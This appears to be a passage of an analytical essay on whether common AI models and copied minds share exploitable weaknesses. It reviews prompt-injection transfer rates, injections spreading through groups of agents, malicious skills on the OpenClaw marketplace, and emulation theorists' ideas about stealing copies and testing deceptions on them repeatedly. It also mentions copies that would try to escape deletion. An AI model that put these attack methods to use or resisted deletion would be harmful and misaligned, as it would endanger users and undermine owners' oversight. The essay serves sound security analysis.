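*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a test in which researchers tuned attack texts to one small model, Qwen3-4B, then tried them unchanged on seven others. They tuned some texts for a single task and others for many. The table gives the success rates for the Qwen models, all made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and for one Google model.

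| Model attacked | Texts for a single task | Texts for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original target) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The attacks kept much of their success on other Qwen models but mostly failed on models from other makers. The paper treats even Gemini's 7.7% as a partial exception. Their specificity is therefore a matter of degree, whereas a software exploit usually works or doesn't. But the test used only 20 pairs of tasks, and the original target was the smallest Qwen model, so the attacks may have worked less well on the larger ones because of their size. To check this, the researchers would have had to tune attacks to a large model and try them on the small one.

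Attacks that rely on persuasion carried over from one model to another much better in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025). When an injection hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5 on a task, it also hijacked other models on the same task 82.5% of the time on average. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figure was 90%. Injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, carried over only 39.1% of the time. Appeals to what other people do, and to consistency, worked on the widest range of models.

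Part of the gap between 82.5% and 39.1% arises because the two rates have different denominators. Suppose injections hijack a strong model on 10 tasks out of 100 and a weak one on 40, with 8 tasks in common. The rate from strong to weak is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and the rate from weak to strong is 8 out of 40, or 20%.

The attacks that worked on the strongest model were mostly a subset of those that worked on weaker ones. Rarity therefore doesn't protect a weak model as it protects a rare host from parasites, because an attack made for GPT-5 will probably work on the weak model too. Its users would need a stronger model for protection.

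Both results can be right. Automatically tuned text probably exploits quirks of particular weights, while persuasion exploits most models' tendency to follow plausible instructions. Similarly, a trojan is usually written for a particular operating system, while a phishing page can deceive users of any system.

Identical weights don't guarantee that every copy fails together either. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), an attack's success depends on the model, the request and the attack text. Some texts failed on the request they were made for but worked on other requests to the same model. Similarly, in the Qwen test, nearly 40% of the single-task attacks failed on the model they were tuned to.

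### Groups of agents

Agents that exchange messages can also pass on malicious instructions, much as machines pass on worms. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes two experiments from 2024. In one, called Prompt Infection, a compromised agent copied the malicious text and sent it to connected agents. In the other, called Agent Smith, a manipulated image spread between agents through their shared conversations and memories.

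*INFA-Guard* (2026) reports tests of such attacks on groups of agents that all ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, between 18.0% and 67.5% of the agents ended up behaving maliciously or incorrectly, depending on the attack. An existing defence, G-Safeguard, reduced the range to between 6.7% and 31.7%, even though the agents still all ran the same model. Some of the attacks tried to make agents answer exam questions wrongly, so a few of the failures may have been ordinary mistakes.

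Mixing models from different makers would slow the spread only if an instruction works less often on models it wasn't made for. Suppose every compromised agent sends its instruction to five others at random. The instruction works on 61.3% of agents that run the model it was made for and on 5% of agents that run another maker's model.

| Models in the group | Agents that each compromised agent misleads |
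|---|---|
| One | 3.1 |
| Two, in equal numbers | 1.7 |
| Five, in equal numbers | 0.8 |

As with computer worms, an outbreak needs a figure above 1, so having five makers is enough to stop this one, but having two is not. If the instruction also works on 50% of the other makers' agents, as a persuasive one might, the last figure rises to 2.6 and mixing doesn't stop the outbreak. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also treats failures among agents as an epidemic. Real agents don't choose their contacts at random, and *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) emphasises that network structure and shared memory determine how fast an attack spreads.

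Mixing models might also help agents that check one another's work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents on one model failing together on the same input, so that their agreement looks like reliability. The term describes a possible failure, not a measured one. If three agents decide by majority and an attack has an independent 1% chance of misleading each one, it misleads the majority about 0.03% of the time. If the agents share every weakness, it misleads the majority 1% of the time, as often as it would mislead a single agent.

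The evidence conflicts on whether models from different makers have different weaknesses. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests in which various combinations of models from different families filled the roles in writing and reviewing code, choosing whom to hire, and reviewing scientific papers. The harms persisted because the families shared blind spots. Knight and Leveson found something similar among programmers in 1986.

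*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) found the opposite. In its tests, some agents were made malicious, and the system was more secure when its agents came from a larger number of models. Adding agents to each task also helped slightly. The system combines the answers of several agents working on the same task, so honest agents can outweigh a malicious one, but voting can't correct a mistake that every agent makes. This design may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the hiring test in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* also included a hostile agent.

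*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studied debates with one malicious participant and made no general claim about whether mixed panels are safe. That caution seems right, because a model from another maker may resist an attack that fools the rest, but it may also be a weaker model that more attacks can fool. The simulations of whole networks had the same problem when the added versions of a program were worse than the original.

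### OpenClaw's marketplace

OpenClaw comes closest to being a case of real attackers following a suddenly popular AI system. It is an open-source agent, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, that people run on their own computers as an assistant. It became very popular in early 2026. Users extend it by downloading "skills", which are mostly written instructions for the agent, from a public marketplace named ClawHub. The platform here is the agent program and its marketplace, not a language model.

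Attackers took months to follow phone buyers to Android, but they reached OpenClaw during its first surge in popularity. SC Media noted at the time that OpenClaw had only recently become popular. Secure Blink, a security news site, dates the first group of at least 14 malicious skills to 27–29 January and says the total had passed 230 by 1 February. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Koi Security then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 tried to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

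Switching to this new target took attackers almost no work. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill needs no conventional exploit, because a user who installs it gives it the agent's access to files and accounts.

The counts of malicious skills differ widely. Unit 42 cites an estimate by the antivirus company Bitdefender that about 17% of the early skills it analysed were malicious, while Koi's audit found 12%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another team, Antiy CERT, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts. That is over three times the number Koi had found a few days earlier, and equal to about 40% of all the skills Koi examined. Antiy may have included skills that ClawHub had already removed, or many more may have been uploaded that week. One account had published 677 of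 the 1,184, so the total reflects how much a few publishers uploaded and is a poor guide to the number of attackers. None of these counts gives the number of victims.

There is some evidence that the attackers cared about popularity. They gave malicious skills names resembling those of popular ones and inflated download counts so that their skills would rank higher in searches, which would make little sense in a marketplace with no visitors.

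But weak security explains at least as much as popularity does. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that publishing on ClawHub took only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old, and that nobody verified publishers' identities. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) compares the danger to that of npm and a similar registry for Python, which also let strangers publish code. An equally popular marketplace with strict review would help to separate the effects of popularity and weak security, as Apple's App Store did for phones. An obscure marketplace with ClawHub's rules would also help.

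ClawHub's later history is a weaker test, because the marketplace's defences improved as it grew. Xiong and Zhang (2026) count 33,399 skills on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June in *After the Party*. The June count is nearly 23 times the number Koi had audited. By July, according to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), ClawHub was checking skills with VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, and with a scanner from Nvidia. It also used a language model to assess whether each skill requested more access than it needed.

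Of the 61,990 skills with results from all three scanners that Xiong and Zhang examined, VirusTotal labelled 210 malicious, or 0.3%. Koi had found 12% in February. The two figures come from different methods, and VirusTotal flagged only about a quarter of the skills that human reviewers in the study thought deserved a closer look. Even if it missed three-quarters of the malicious ones, the true share would be about 1.4%. (Counting everything that any scanner called suspicious gives 39%, but the scanners disagreed about nearly all of those skills. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026), an earlier survey of 26,502 skills, also found a considerable portion flagged and many records incomplete.)

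The share of malicious skills seems to have fallen while the marketplace grew. The June count leaves out anything ClawHub had blocked or removed, so the fall doesn't show that attackers lost interest. It does suggest that the marketplace's checks affected users' risk more than its size did. The attackers probably came when they did because the marketplace was popular, and they could publish so much because its checks were weak. Xiong and Zhang describe the rapid growth as a burden on reviewers and "not demonstrated insecurity".

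### What writers on brain emulation say about security

Philosophers and economists have discussed whole brain emulation, a more extreme kind of copied mind. An emulation would be a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one, so any claim about the security of emulations is conjecture.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes the philosopher Anders Sandberg, who says emulated minds would be easy to harm because anybody with access to the computer running them could erase or alter them, or copy them without their knowledge. Chomanski concludes that emulations would be safer under several competing institutions than under a single central one, because they would depend less on any one party's goodwill.

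Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can keep control of their computing time, emulation is comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries. Publishing the technology openly would make it safer in the first case but could make it more dangerous in the second. They tentatively favour openness.

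In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft". A thief could torture or enslave the stolen copy, learn its secrets, or profit from training that others had paid for. Hanson thinks many defences would be available. He also expects competition to push wages down close to the cost of the hardware, which would remove most of the profit from owning slaves.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects the temptation to steal to be unprecedented, because emulated workers would make up far more of a firm's costs than software does today. He differs from Hanson mainly in his assumptions about prices. Suppose a copy earns $1.20 for every $1.00 of hardware it needs. A thief who rents the hardware makes 20 cents, but one who also steals the computing time makes $1.20. Theft is also more profitable if an owner limits the number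 of copies to keep their wages high. Shulman expects owners to want this, since unlimited copying would drive wages down and leave no money to improve the emulation.

These arguments explain why attackers would want copies of minds, but they don't establish whether common minds would be in more danger than rare ones.

### What an attacker could do with one copy

Shulman describes how an owner could test an emulation's loyalty by saving its state, running many copies through staged situations, and observing how they react. A thief with one saved state could use the same method to look for a weakness. Suppose each attempt to deceive the mind has a 0.1% chance of working. An attacker who gets one attempt on the real target will almost certainly fail, and the target may raise the alarm. An attacker with a stolen copy can restart it after every failure. The chance of finding something that works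 is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000.

An attack that works on one copy should then work on every other copy in the same state, so this kind of practice favours attacks tailored to a specific target. Measurements on language models give some support for this, because the Qwen attacks succeeded far more often on the exact model the researchers held than on any other.

A thief can practise on a rare mind as easily as on a common one, so practice alone doesn't put common minds at greater risk. But a common mind gives thieves more chances to obtain the first copy. If a thief has a 0.1% chance each year of stealing any given copy, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 1% for a mind with 10 copies and 63% for a mind with 1,000. If one theft exposes every copy, each copy of the common mind is about 63 times as likely to be exposed as each copy of the rare one.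 Geer's formula for a firm has the same form, and it doesn't assume that attackers prefer the common type either. The result assumes that the thefts are independent. A thousand copies in one well-guarded data centre might be no easier to steal from than ten, and for a model whose weights anyone can download, the number of copies makes no difference to this risk.

An attacker may also target the computer a mind runs on instead of the mind itself. Sandberg's warning about erasure and alteration applies to every emulation on a compromised system, whoever the original person was. Such an attack is specific to the operating system or the emulation software, so an unusual mind running on common software would still be exposed.

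Copies also stop being identical once they have different experiences, as Hanson notes, so a deception that works on last month's saved state may fail on a copy that has learned something since. But he and Shulman expect strong reasons to keep copies alike. In Hanson's account, most emulations are temporary copies that exist for one short task. In Shulman's, groups of copies accept deletion after a limited time so that their values can't drift apart, and this practice would also preserve their shared weaknesses.

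*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that randomness in a language model's answers produces only superficial variety. Differences in memory may matter more, though memory can also help attackers. The 2024 work on spreading attacks found that malicious effects lasted when an attack reached an agent's memory.

### A thousand copies

Suppose an owner runs 1,000 copies of mind A, and each year one attacker tries to mislead them, with a 1% chance of success on any given copy. If the copies' weaknesses are independent, the attacker misleads about 10 of them. If the copies share every weakness, the attacker has a 99% chance of misleading none and a 1% chance of misleading all 1,000. The average is 10 in both cases, but shared weaknesses make the losses correlated. Neither case assumes that the attacker prefers common types.

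Attackers can show a preference only if they have more than one target to choose from. Suppose there is also a mind B, with 100 copies, and a second attacker with the same chance of success. If the attackers have no preference, one tries A and the other tries B, but if they prefer the more common mind, both try A.

| | Risk to each copy of A | Copies of A misled, on average | Chance that all of A fail | Risk to each copy of B |
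|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent weaknesses, no preference | 1% | 10 | almost zero | 1% |
| Shared weaknesses, no preference | 1% | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Independent weaknesses, preference for A | 2% | 20 | almost zero | 0% |
| Shared weaknesses, preference for A | 2% | 20 | 2% | 0% |

(The exact figures in the last two rows are 1.99% and 19.9.) Sharing weaknesses changes only the chance of total failure, while attackers' preference for common targets changes the risk to each copy. A copy of A would be safer as a copy of B only if attackers have that preference.

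As with overlapping exploits, the doubling disappears if both attackers always find the same weakness. The risk to A then stays at 1%, while the risk to B falls to zero.

Real copies probably fall between the extremes. If a successful attack works on 61.3% of copies, like the best Qwen attacks on their original target, it misleads 613 out of 1,000. An attack like that needs to succeed in only 1.6% of years to give the same average of 10. (The 61.3% came from different tasks on one model, so applying it to copies with different histories is a guess.)

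Whether attackers would prefer common targets depends on how much time and money an attack takes, as it did for platforms A and B. If practicing on stolen copies takes little of either, it could reduce the advantage of being rare.

### Repairing every copy at once

As with Windows, an owner who discovers an attack on one copy can quickly change all of them, which has no equivalent among clonal animals. The developer of a language model can retrain it, add a filter or withdraw it, and the change immediately affects every user of the service. But people who have downloaded the weights keep the old version.

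Restoring copies from a saved state undoes the damage but leaves them open to the same attack, so the owner has to change something as well. Restoring also works badly if the copies share information. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* warns that undoing an attack becomes much harder once agents share memory, because malicious material in that memory can mislead the restored agents again.

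Deleting compromised copies is more drastic. In Shulman's account, a group of copies with shared aims would accept the deletion of some members, whereas self-concerned copies would try to escape. The owner of such a group could therefore delete every compromised copy without resistance. But an attacker would also gain from stealing the power to change or delete all copies. By altering the saved state from which the owner makes new copies, an attacker could compromise all of them without having to mislead any of them.

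Several kinds of mind could guard against this by watching one another. Shulman suggests that countries that distrust each other could enforce treaties with joint teams of copies, one from each side's lineage, each with its own way of raising the alarm. He means the teams to prevent cheating, but they would also protect against an attack that works on only one lineage. The results on mixed groups of language models are the closest evidence on whether such teams would work, and they conflict.

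### Who decides what to copy

Parasites make a common host rarer by killing or weakening it, whereas copied minds would become rarer only if somebody stopped copying them. Hanson expects owners to create emulations to fill jobs, with most wages going to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of copies of one person. Shulman thinks that even a modest advantage in productivity could let one lineage outbid the others for computing power. In both accounts, attacks affect a lineage's share only through its profits.

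If competition were that intense, even small losses to attackers could change which lineage owners copy. Suppose a copy of lineage A produces $100 of work a year and a copy of lineage B produces $97, and attacks cost nothing per copy of B. Owners still prefer A if attacks cost $2 per copy of A, but they start copying B if attacks cost $4. Lock-in kept people on Windows, but these owners would only need to copy a different file. The adoption test might therefore be easier to pass for copied minds than for desktop computers.

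Other forces would favour the common type. Hanson expects the major clans to know each other well and to discriminate against less common ones. He also expects less variety in products generally. Even so, 1,000 clans of equal size would be far more varied than the operating systems on desktop computers. If every clan ran on the same emulation software, they would be less varied than they seemed. Shulman expects some improvements developed on one emulation to work on unrelated ones, and those would be shared components too.

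The shares of A and B would reverse only if attackers followed owners from A to B after a delay. If they followed at once, owners would settle on a mixture in which attacks on A cost $3 more per copy than attacks on B, and the shares would stop changing. On ClawHub, attackers arrived within weeks at most, using malware that already existed. Unlimited practice on a stolen copy could shorten the delay further. Owners would have little reason to switch to B if attackers could learn to mislead it in a night, whereas a year's delay would give them time to make millions of copies in the belief that it was safe.
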